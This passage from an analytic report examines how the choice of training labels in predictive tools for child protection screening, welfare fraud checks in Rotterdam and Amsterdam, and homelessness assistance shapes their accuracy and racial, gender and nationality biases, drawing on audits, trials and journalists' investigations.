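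Saxena and colleagues also built a model of the caseworkers' overall risk ratings. One of the strongest predictors was how well the parent cooperated with the agency. A parent who refuses help may be endangering a child, or may distrust an agency that can take the child away. If a rating like this becomes a training label, the model may learn to score families partly on how they get along with caseworkers. A removal order could carry some of the same judgement. Saxena and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that a caseworker's opinion of risk explains most of the variation in which children are removed, even when the agency uses a numerical tool.

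### Values outside the label

The best-known critical audit of the Allegheny tool is *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They obtained data and model weights from the county and analysed a variant of the tool's second version. They identified three values in its design, all three mainly in the features and in how the county groups scores rather than in the label.

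The audit calls the first "risky by association". A family might have children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18, and the hotline call might be about the youngest. The county could show a worker the youngest child's score or all three scores, but its rule labels the whole family high risk. When the auditors looked at children individually, similar shares of children from Black and other families received most scores, though not 1 and 20. The household rule labeled 33 percent of Black households high risk, compared with 20 percent of others. Family size did not explain the gap, because Black households had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

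The second value is that more data is better. The model used juvenile probation records, which appeared in 27 percent of reports on Black households and 9 percent of reports on other households. When the auditors retrained the model without these records, its accuracy score fell only from 0.739 to 0.737. Mental health service records could also raise a risk score. The auditors found pairs of people who matched on every other feature, and the one whose alleged abuser had such a record scored up to three points higher.

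The third concerns records that families can never change. A parent who was once in the county jail keeps that record, regardless of the charge or how long ago it was. Such a record applied to 65 percent of reports on Black households and 40 percent of reports on other households.

A county could correct all three of these problems and still train the tool on removals, or train it on injuries and leave all three in place. The two questions overlap in one respect, because the auditors measured what the model would lose without probation records by testing how well it still predicted removal. That test shows that the records add little to a forecast of what the agency and the courts will do, but not whether they help to identify children in danger. The auditors recognise this difficulty and ask how anyone can judge the tool's errors when it predicts the agency's own future actions and also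 influences them. The county had not commented on the auditors' findings when they were published.

### The tool alone, and the tool with its users

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions hotline staff made between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical policy in which the tool's score alone would determine whom to investigate. Under that policy, the county would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The county has never used the tool this way.

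Shortly after the researchers finished the paper, the county told them that some identification numbers in their data were wrong and that they should select the cases differently. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on corrected data, with 35,697 child records instead of 51,750.

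| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20 points |
| Staff with the tool, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 points |
| Tool alone, corrected data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool, corrected data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The main result still held after the correction. If the tool had made the decisions, the racial gap in investigation rates would have been more than twice as large as it was under staff decisions. This is partly because more children of both races would have been investigated, but the relative gap would also have been larger. Black children would have been 36 percent more likely than white children to be investigated, compared with 16 percent under staff decisions.

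The tool's apparent advantage in accuracy disappeared when the data were corrected. In the original data, the tool made the right prediction for 51.0 percent of children and staff did so for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. The researchers no longer think the data can show which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison makes sense, because staff are not trying to predict removal two years ahead.

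In interviews, most staff told the researchers that they were not deliberately trying to reduce racial gaps. A co-author explains in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that staff thought the tool scored people too high if they had a long history with public agencies, and that they used old records to understand the present situation rather than to count against the parents. One worker said a parent's old prison term had "nothing to do with what's going on today".

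A technical fault in the tool's first year gives further evidence that staff did not simply follow the score. For some calls, the screen displayed the wrong score. The county department cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, who found that staff decisions matched the unseen correct scores better than the wrong ones displayed.

These results are for the first version of the tool, which still included the repeat-call model. The designers later said that this model gave too much weight to Black children. The 17.9-point gap therefore cannot be attributed to the removal label alone, and Cheng and colleagues did not test how large the gap would be with a different label.

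### Racial gaps before and after the tool

A tool's recommendations can show a large racial gap and still reduce the gap in the decisions people make. If staff used to treat Black and white families differently even when their scores were the same, applying one rule to both can make those decisions more alike, even if more Black families have high scores.

Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated the tool's effect in practice by comparing the gap in screen-in rates between reports on Black and white children before and after the tool's introduction in August 2016. They assumed that the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with the same risk score, the gap was about 6 points, and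 the tool reduced it by 3.1.

They also studied removals within three months. For this outcome, they could use a control group of abuse allegations that state law always requires the county to investigate, so the tool's recommendations do not apply to them. Compared with this group, the racial gap in removals shrank by 1.7 points, or 48 percent. The estimate met only a loose standard of statistical significance. It is also smaller than the 73 percent reduction in the county department's 2024 summary, which relied on an earlier draft of the study.

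The effect on screening was strongest for the highest scores. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024), in an earlier version of the paper, report that the racial gap in screening fell by 6 points, or 65 percent, among reports with scores of 18 to 20. The software sets most of these reports to "screen in" by default, so the default seems to have mattered more than the score itself. The overall gap fell sharply in the year the county introduced the tool but widened again later, while the reduction among the highest scores lasted. Differences between hotline workers also narrowed, and fewer workers had very large racial gaps in their decisions.

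These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared staff using the tool with the tool acting alone, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues compared them with staff who had no tool. But the size of the improvement is uncertain. In the corrected data of Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, the simple gap fell only slightly, from 7.8 points before the tool to 7.1 after. Those data covered fewer years and counted children rather than reports.

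Rittenhouse and colleagues go further and argue that the tool improved the welfare of both Black and white children. They count it as a mistake when staff screened out a report and a child entered foster care within six months, or when staff screened in a report and no child did. The first kind fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children. The second kind also fell slightly for both groups, but rose among the highest-scoring reports.

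This is the weakest part of the case for the tool, because removal serves as both the training label and the test of success. If investigators remove Black children too readily, a tool that sends investigators to more of the families whose children they will remove appears to make fewer mistakes, whether or not those children were in danger. The same problem affects a California comparison that the county department cites. Families picked out by a model based on the Allegheny work were more likely than those picked out by a standard checklist to go on to have a child in foster care, further reports and an upheld allegation. All three measures come from the child protection system's own records.

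Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclosed in 2024 that the county had paid them to build the tool, though not for this study. The payment does not justify dismissing their results, since the comparison with abuse allegations is a sensible design and they report the later rebound. But it is a good reason to want evidence from people who did not build the tool, using outcomes that the agency did not decide.

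### A trial that measured injuries

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) provides such evidence from a randomised trial in Colorado. Vaithianathan's centre in Auckland, not Grimon or Mills, developed the tool and supplied the scores and random assignments. The study is part of a wider research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. In the county studied, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. Teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for a random half of families and no score for the rest. Families stayed in the same group if they were reported again. As in Allegheny, the score was based on the chance of removal within two years. It used the family's past records but nothing from the current allegation, which the team heard separately. The software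 set no default decision, and teams did not have to look at the score, but they looked at it in at least 73 percent of the cases where it was available.

Grimon and Mills then followed the children through statewide hospital records. They combined six measures into an index of harm: urgent admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, exposure to drugs or alcohol, confirmed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. They excluded the first 30 days because an investigation can lead to a medical visit.

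Children in families whose scores were available had an index 0.05 standard deviations lower than other children (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not. Admissions involving an injury fell by 21 percent, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13 (p = 0.068). All six measures improved, but none was statistically significant on its own at the 5 percent level. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not the way they combined them. The result held under most other ways of combining them, though in the weakest case the p-value rose to 0.10.

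This finding depended on hospital records. The trial found no significant change in repeat calls or removals, so anyone who had looked only at the agency's records would have concluded that the tool achieved nothing. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals. Even a clear change would have been hard to interpret, because more removals could mean that social workers were finding more children in danger or breaking up more families needlessly. A fall in injuries is easier to interpret. Hospital records miss some neglect, but the agency's decisions do not determine what doctors write down.

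The trial therefore counts against the strongest version of the critics' argument. A model trained on past removals, including whatever prejudices shaped them, probably helped social workers protect children. In the control group, where no team had seen the scores, children with higher scores also later had more harm recorded in their hospital records.

The trial does not show that removal was a good choice of label, because no group of families received scores from a model trained on another outcome, such as injuries, for comparison. The benefit also did not come from following the score. Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the scores. Instead, teams with the tool made different choices among families with similar scores, and the children they did not investigate had less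 harm afterwards than the children not investigated by teams without it.

Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation. Teams with the tool more often mentioned siblings, custody and recent changes in the family in their notes. If this explanation is right, a plain summary of past records might have worked too. Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the benefit came partly from teams being reminded to consider the family's history, whatever the score was.

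The result also doesn't carry over to Allegheny's default rule. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated the highest-scoring 30 percent of children. Even on assumptions that favoured the tool, this rule would have done no better at preventing harm than social workers who could see the score, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children. Automatically investigating children with the very highest scores might have helped when teams worked without the tool, but would have added little once they could see the scores.

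The trial's results on race are in the same direction as the Allegheny study's. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the difference largely disappeared. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, too few to estimate how large the effect would be elsewhere.

### A Danish label that counted help as harm

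Developers in Denmark used a much broader label than removal, which is a single, serious event. Danish law requires social workers to make an initial assessment within 24 hours of receiving a report about a child, and the number of reports rose by 42 percent between 2015 and 2019. A research team inspired by the Allegheny tool built a model called Decision Support and tried it on 208 cases in two municipalities from November 2018 to February 2019.

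In *Failing Our Youngest*, Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024), who had no part in building the model, audited it after a freedom of information request. They obtained the formula but not the training data, and the developers declined to share their code or test results.

The developers trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015. They labelled a child as maltreated if, within 180 days, the child went into foster care or a similar placement, or the authorities received a severe new report or started a preventive measure. Severe reports included abuse of the child, drug or alcohol problems in a parent, and crimes committed by the child. Preventive measures under Danish law range from foster care to financial help, daycare and a place in a youth club. The auditors could not establish whether the developers had counted all of these measures. If they did, a child given a place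 in a youth club could have the same "maltreated" label as a child reported for being abused or for committing a crime.

The formula has only nine inputs, and the child's age is one of the most important. Older children get higher scores. Based on the published numbers, a one-year-old with no earlier reports who is now reported as a victim of physical or sexual abuse scores 6 out of 10. A 17-year-old with no earlier reports, and a new report that mentions no abuse, crime or parental drug use, scores 8.

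The label probably explains why teenagers rank above younger children. Teenagers commit more crimes than toddlers, and youth clubs are for older children, so a label that includes both will be positive more often for teenagers. Nobody outside the project can confirm this without the training data. But a social worker who has 24 hours to act and sees a teenager ranked above a baby would need to know what the developers had counted as maltreatment.

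## Evidence from welfare fraud checks and housing help

The Danish model may have given a place in a youth club the same label as child abuse. The Dutch city of Rotterdam similarly put honest mistakes and deliberate cheating under one label. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, its code and the training data, but not the labels. The city had meant to withhold all the training data but accidentally left it in the source code of some charts.

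### One label for mistakes and fraud

The data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Each was labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and about half were labeled "yes". The city uses more neutral words in *Re-examining benefit recipients*, its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. There, an official investigates and then determines whether the benefit was lawful, and "unlawful" means that the payments did not match the person's real situation. This is a finding label, and it does not depend on the person's intent.

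Welfare recipients in Rotterdam must promptly report changes in their finances and living situation. The city attributes many violations to this duty, which many recipients don't understand. Suppose that of 1,000 recipients who speak fluent Dutch, 50 hide income on purpose and 100 make a mistake on a form. Of 1,000 who struggle with Dutch, 50 hide income on purpose and 250 make a mistake. A model trained only on deliberate fraud would give both groups a score of 0.05, while one trained on a label that merges fraud with mistakes would give the first group 0.15 and the second 0.30. Every label is correct, because all 300 people in the second group did break a rule. But an official who takes 0.30 for a fraud risk will suspect people of cheating when they are more likely to have made a mistake on a form.

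The norm in this label is that every breach counts the same, whatever the reason. Whether that makes sense depends on what happens to people with high scores. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes quickly and adjust payments before people got into trouble. For that purpose a mistake matters as much as a lie, so the merged label fits, and a phone call or help with the paperwork would be a reasonable response. But some of the people the model picked faced home visits in which investigators reportedly searched the laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors led to benefit cuts and large repayment demands. The city was selecting people for a process designed to catch cheats, using a label suited to correcting payments. The British model that Coston describes raises the same difficulty, because it treats any inaccuracy in a claim as a positive.

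### How people got into the data

Rotterdam investigated some people at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some as part of checks on whole categories, such as all men in a particular postcode. All of these cases went into the training data. About 21 percent of people in the random sample had broken a rule, compared with about half of those in the training data.

Lighthouse Reports explains how such a mixture can bias a model even if no investigator is prejudiced. Suppose 20 percent of both men and women have broken a rule. The city investigates 500 men chosen at random and finds 100 violations. It investigates 200 women chosen at random and finds 40 violations, then investigates 300 more women after tips from neighbours and finds 180. The recorded violation rate is 20 percent for men and 44 percent (220 of 500) for women, so the model rates women as more than twice as risky.

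This error is the opposite of the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth describe, in which officials investigate a group on weaker grounds and so find less. The direction depends on how good the grounds are. Accurate tips make a group look riskier than it is, while a sweep through all the young men in one neighbourhood brings in many who have done nothing wrong and makes the group look safe by comparison. Rotterdam used both methods and declined to say which people entered the data by which method, so outsiders can't work out which groups the selection hurt.

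The city also rebuilt the model every year using the results of the latest investigations, including those the model had prompted. This created the kind of feedback loop described earlier, although the continuing random and category checks will have weakened it.

The city's data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other feature, and younger people scored higher. The city's register entry lists age among the information the algorithm did not process, which is hard to reconcile with the model file the journalists tested.

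### What the journalists could and could not test

To isolate the effect of one feature, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training data and changed only that feature. For example, it made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other. The journalists ran both copies through the model and counted how many people scored above the cut-off for the riskiest 10 percent. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above it. People with poor Dutch, as measured by about 20 language variables, were 2.2 times as likely as people with good Dutch. Parents' share of the high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of the data as a whole, but giving everyone one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other things that parents had in common.

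The journalists could not test whether the higher scores were wrong because the city refused, on privacy grounds, to release the labels, ideally those of people chosen at random. Three explanations for the language penalty therefore remain possible. Past investigators may have been quicker to find against migrants, people with poor Dutch may have made more mistakes on forms, or the city may have selected them in ways that turned up more violations. Only the first would mean that the model had learned a prejudice from its labels.

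The model also used officials' judgements as features. Of its 315 inputs, 54 were caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as whether someone's clothes and make-up suited a job application. The software turned any written comment into a 1 and an empty field into a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that their notes would be used to calculate a fraud score.

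In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue that Dutch welfare policy has long measured women against an ideal of the nuclear family, and that publicly funded research in the 1970s linked Surinamese and Antillean single mothers with reliance on welfare. They say the model's indicators on households, past relationships and language courses continue this tradition, and that a careful reading of the list of indicators would have revealed the bias before anyone used the model.

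The history helps explain why a city would think of collecting such data. But you can't tell from a list of inputs how a model will use them, because the weights come from the labels. Someone reading the list for Rotterdam's model would have had reason to worry about both being single and the length of the person's current or last relationship. Being single had little effect on the score, while relationship length had a clear effect.

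### Why Rotterdam stopped

The city suspended the model in 2021 after a critical outside review, according to the Pulitzer Center. That year the city's audit office published Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* (2021) ("coloured technology"), and the city's executive accepted all its recommendations. The audit office had named fluency in Dutch as a variable that could lead to unwanted discrimination. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it changed the variables four times but could not remove the bias its own tests had found. It then tried to design a better model but gave up because it could not rule out that the inputs would reveal people's origins. The journalists published their findings only in March 2023, so their reporting did not cause the suspension, although some later accounts suggest it did.

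In the city's own evaluation, the model was also only 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. If the comparison used the rate in the random sample, the model would find about 32 violations per 100 investigations instead of 21.

Rotterdam's stated reasons for stopping mostly concern the model's inputs. The city also acknowledged that the range of infractions the model had to detect was a fundamental challenge. Removing the language variables, or any other questionable input, would not have solved that problem, because the label would still have put a late form and a hidden salary in the same category.

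### Amsterdam's "investigation-worthy" label

Amsterdam wanted to avoid the mistakes of cities like Rotterdam. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications and decide which to pass to investigators. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city consulted experts, tested for bias and gave journalists several versions of the model. Officials hoped Smart Check would reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that were justified, and be less biased than human caseworkers. The model used 15 features, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality or age.

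The developers trained the algorithm on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. City officials admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The label is ambiguous because an application can deserve a closer look and still turn out to be in order. Figures from a city official suggest that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, yet more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy. Either the label covered more than proven wrongdoing, or the training cases differed from ordinary investigations of applications.

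The training data also had too large a share of positives. It was over 50 percent, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in ordinary practice, so a model trained on this data will give ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56. As a rough illustration, suppose the share of positives is 50 percent in the training data and 7 percent in ordinary applications, and that the two differ in no other way. A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. The odds of a positive are 1 in the training data and 0.07 / 0.93 = 0.075 in practice, so the corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096, a probability of about 0.09.

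The threshold formula given earlier implies that, at a real cut-off of 0.56, a needless investigation would be slightly worse than a missed case. At 0.09, a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation. The calculation is crude, partly because 7 percent is the share caseworkers flagged, not the share that deserved flagging. But it shows how a city could adopt a much harsher policy than it intended without anyone arguing for it. Rotterdam was less exposed to this problem because it ranked recipients and investigated roughly the top 1,000, whatever their scores.

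### Four measures of fairness

Amsterdam tested its first model by comparing the model's flags with human reviewers' conclusions. The table gives the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| Measure | What it counts | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged people who did not need investigating | 33.33% | 39.60% |
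| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flagged wrongly | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Share of those who did not need investigating whom the model flagged anyway | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of the measures. It treated Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake. Both can be true because the recorded rates of positives differed. The table implies that reviewers considered about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. These shares are far above 7 percent, so the table describes a selected set of cases rather than ordinary applicants. When two groups' rates differ like this, an imperfect model can't satisfy every measure, and improving one tends to worsen another.

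The city chose to equalise the false positive share so that needless investigations would burden each group equally. It considered the false discovery rate too focused on efficiency. This value judgement was not hidden, since the city recorded the choice and its reasons. But the city had no comparable record for the judgements in its labels, and all four measures are calculated as if those judgements were correct.

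### Reweighting the training data

People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to get a wrong flag from the first model. The city tried to fix this by changing how much each past case counted in training:

1. Among people labelled investigation-worthy, it gave those with a Western nationality more weight and those with a non-Western nationality less.
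2. Among people labelled not investigation-worthy, it did the opposite.
3. It trained the model again on the same cases and labels, with the new weights.

In an invented example, the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of them positive, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them positive. If each Western positive counts as 1.25 cases and each Western negative as 0.83, the group has 50 positives and 50 negatives. Weights of 0.83 for the non-Western positives and 1.25 for the negatives produce the same balance. A feature that is more common among non-Western applicants then no longer predicts a positive label for that reason alone.

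Reweighting makes the two groups' rates more alike without identifying which labels were wrong. It does so whether the original gap came from biased investigators, the choice of cases or a real difference in how often people made errors. A city that reweights has decided that the gap should not influence the scores, whatever caused it.

The method made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal on the earlier applications, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and that gap grew too. The city had tried to correct only for nationality.

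### A pilot with the opposite bias

Amsterdam ran the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, over the objections of a council representing welfare recipients. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. Its errors also fell more heavily on different groups than before.

| | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
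|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, earlier applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no parallel human results to compare. But the Pulitzer Center writes that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an enforcement officer was to check each label the model gave. Whichever account is right, somebody's judgement again determined which flags counted as wrong.

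In November 2023 Amsterdam stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted another year of testing, but acknowledged that the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city returned to screening by caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased in its own analysis.

### Why the bias changed direction

Copying the caseworkers does not explain the first model's errors, because the model did not repeat their pattern of mistakes. Caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, while the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often.

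However, this doesn't show that the labels were unbiased. The comparison covers the officials who decide which applications look suspicious, but the training labels came from the investigations. Investigators could have been harsher on migrants than the officials who sent them the cases, and the model could have learned this from the labels. The bias tests can't determine whether that happened because they treat the reviewers' conclusions as correct.

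Rambachan and Roth's bias reversal fits the first model better. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants and women to investigators on weaker grounds, the reversal would make the model more likely to flag non-Dutch applicants and men, as Smart Check did at first. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of errors, and neither the city nor the journalists tested it. It also assumes that the investigators' findings were sound.

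The change in the pilot needs a separate explanation, because the labels had not changed. There are several candidates:

- **The reweighting went too far.** The city set its weights to cancel a gap in old data. If the gap was smaller among people applying in 2023, the same weights would tilt the errors towards Dutch applicants. This doesn't explain the change for men and women, whom the city had not reweighted, unless it was a side effect like the one on parents.
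- **The cut-off was too low.** Lighthouse Reports considers this the likely reason for the many wrong flags, and thinks that the city could have fixed it by raising the cut-off. But a low cut-off alone does not explain which groups got the extra flags.
- **The difference was partly chance.** Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men and 12.2 percent of the women. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about one time in six. If the rates were 20 and 24.4 percent, it would do so only about one time in 30.
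- **Reviewers applied a different standard.** Before the pilot, experts checked the model's flags knowing that nothing would happen to the applicants. In the pilot, their conclusions had consequences. If officials interpret "investigation-worthy" differently in the two settings, the two sets of error rates do not measure the same thing.

The pilot and the caseworkers wrongly flagged the same groups disproportionately, although a model chose the cases in the pilot and people chose the others. In both, enforcement staff assessed real applications. If those staff find fewer problems with Dutch applicants and women, either because there are fewer or because they judge them more gently, both groups will appear to be wrongly flagged more often, whether a model or a person chose the cases. A second set of reviewers who did not know the applicant's sex or nationality could have tested this.

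The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own results when it reran the analysis for the journalists, so small differences between the stages deserve little weight. The broad pattern appears in both the city's internal reports and the journalists' analysis.

### Shelter use as a measure of homelessness

A fraud label depends on an investigator's conclusion. Housing agencies can use a record of whether someone entered a shelter as the label, which seems much more like a plain fact.

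Allegheny County, whose child protection model the previous section described, worked with researchers on a model to decide which tenants facing eviction should get help with their rent. The county was helping people roughly in the order they applied. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, trained models on county and state records to pick the 100 tenants most likely to become homeless each month. (The county has a separate algorithm for allocating supportive housing, the subject of Eticas' *Algorithmic Audit of the predictive system for risk of homelessness* (2020).)

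The label is whether the tenant uses homelessness services within 12 months. Someone who loses their home and sleeps on a friend's sofa, in a car or on the street gets a 0 unless they also turn to a shelter or another service. Vajiac and colleagues acknowledge this bias but think it is modest in Allegheny, because winters there are cold and every 12-month period includes one. In a recent one-day count, 83 percent of the homeless people the county found were in shelters, but such a count is unlikely to find people sleeping on sofas. If one community relies more on relatives and another on shelters, the model will rate the first as needing less help.

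Of the 100 people the best models picked, 20 became homeless, compared with 15 for a simple rule that picked those who had most recently been homeless and 3 for an approximation of the existing queue. The models also identified a higher proportion of the Black tenants who became homeless than of the white tenants who did. The researchers wanted this result because Black people make up 14 percent of the county's population but were 60 percent of those who became homeless in the test data.

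The models did much worse on people with no history of homelessness. One of the best found 55 percent of those who became homeless again but only 4 percent of those who became homeless for the first time, though the two groups were about the same size. In one month's data, over 80 percent of the tenants who got help under the existing system had never been homeless. Switching to the model would therefore move money from people at risk of becoming homeless for the first time to people at risk of becoming homeless again. That may be the right policy, but the overall accuracy figures don't show that the switch involves a choice about whom to help.

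The label also depends on past decisions, because rent assistance can prevent the event it records. Vajiac and colleagues cite a Chicago study in which people who called for help when money was available were 76 percent less likely to become homeless within six months than people who called when it had run out. The distortion is probably smaller than at the child protection hotline, because the county helped few of the tenants at highest risk. When the researchers ran the model alongside the existing system for a year without acting on its scores, only 12 of the 100 people it selected had received rent assistance. They were planning a randomised trial to measure the effect of the assistance.

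### Housing placement and the limits of need

For people who are already on the street, the available label is often where an agency eventually placed them. Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, tested whether language models could predict this for 471 clients of an outreach organisation. The label is the highest level of housing each client reached by 2021:

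- 0 for staying on the streets
- 1 for another temporary place, such as a hospital
- 2 for a shelter or transitional housing
- 3 for permanent supportive housing

It does not record how badly a client needed a home, or how ready they were to move into one. The data come from New York, and Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025), in *Optimal Causal Annotations*, explain what lies behind them. Outreach workers can help a client complete a housing application. Whether the client then gets a home depends largely on the supply of housing and on another agency's matching, which neither the client nor the outreach organisation controls. Nwankwo and colleagues therefore assume that outreach affects placement only through the application. For clients with characteristics x,

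P(placement) = P(completed application) × q(x),

where q(x) is the chance that a completed application leads to a home. Suppose 60 percent of the clients in each of two groups complete an application, but one group's applications succeed half the time and the other's a third of the time. Their placement rates will be 30 and 20 percent. A model trained on placements will score the second group lower even though its members did exactly as much to get a home. If landlords discriminate, that discrimination is part of q(x), and so part of the label.

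It is also unclear how an outreach manager should respond to a low score, because the label is consistent with opposite policies. The manager could give more time to clients whom the model expects to stay on the street, because they need it most, or less time, because outreach seems unlikely to help them.

Lee and colleagues gave two Llama language models each client's record, with or without a summary of the outreach workers' notes. They measured how much a model's success at recognising each level of placement varied by race and gender, on a scale where 0 means no difference from the overall rate. The table compares the larger model, after training on past placements, with a conventional model.

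| Model | Accuracy | Average gap between groups | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model, records only | 61.2% | 0.071 | 0.174 |
| Language model, records only | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Language model, records and note summaries | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |

The summaries slightly reduced accuracy but greatly narrowed the gaps. Lee and colleagues conclude that the short, heavily redacted notes did not add bias. The evidence for this is thin, because they kept only 15 percent of the cases for testing, or about 71 people, and the data contained roughly four men for every woman. The gender results may therefore depend on about 14 women spread over four levels of housing.

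In another test, Lee and colleagues pointed out to the models that the best predictor of a client's placement was the highest level the client had reached before 2019. For the smaller model, which had not been trained on the placements, accuracy on the records alone rose from 33.1 to 61.5 percent, while the average gap between groups grew from 0.028 to 0.042. For the larger trained model with the summaries, accuracy did not change but the largest gap rose from 0.097 to 0.470. The researchers suggest that past placements reflect unequal access to housing, so stressing them reinforces the inequality. The same reasoning applies to the label, which is itself a later placement. The study's fairness measure can't detect this, because a correct prediction that someone will be left on the street counts as a success, whatever the reason they were left there.

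Nwankwo and colleagues tried a label closer to what outreach workers can influence. With practitioners, they defined stages of progress towards a housing application and had experts identify them in case notes. Even large language models recognised too little progress when they had not been trained on the experts' labels. Training a smaller model on those labels reduced the error. The new label does not reflect the housing shortage, but it relies on experts to decide what counts as progress. Not everyone in the field would accept it, since the outreach organisation's former founder argues that the only measure that matters is how well people's work helps to get others housed.

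## Auditing and correcting labels

Because Amsterdam's bias tests counted the reviewers' conclusions as correct, they could not reveal bias in the "investigation-worthy" labels. Any accuracy or fairness test that compares a model with its own labels has the same weakness. To find out whether its labels are sound, an agency has to examine them separately, in a label audit.

### A biased model that passes a fairness test

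Suppose a county has investigated 1,000 families in each of two groups, and 200 families in each group have a child in danger. In group A, the caseworkers' findings are all correct. In group B, the caseworkers uphold the allegation against all 200 families with a child in danger, but also against 100 families whose children are safe. A model trained on these findings flags 80 percent of families with an upheld allegation and 10 percent of the others. It cannot distinguish the 100 wrongly upheld allegations from the 200 correctly upheld ones in group B.

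| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families with a child in danger | 200 | 200 |
| Families with an upheld allegation | 200 | 300 |
| Flagged, among those with an upheld allegation | 160 of 200 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Flagged, among those without one | 80 of 800 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| Flagged, among those whose children are safe | 80 of 800 (10%) | 150 of 800 (19%) |

A safe family in group B is almost twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A, but the county can't see this from its files. It can fill in only the three middle rows, and by the two error rates in those rows, the model treats the groups alike. The county might notice that the model flags 310 families in group B and only 240 in group A, but it would see the same difference if more children in group B really were in danger.

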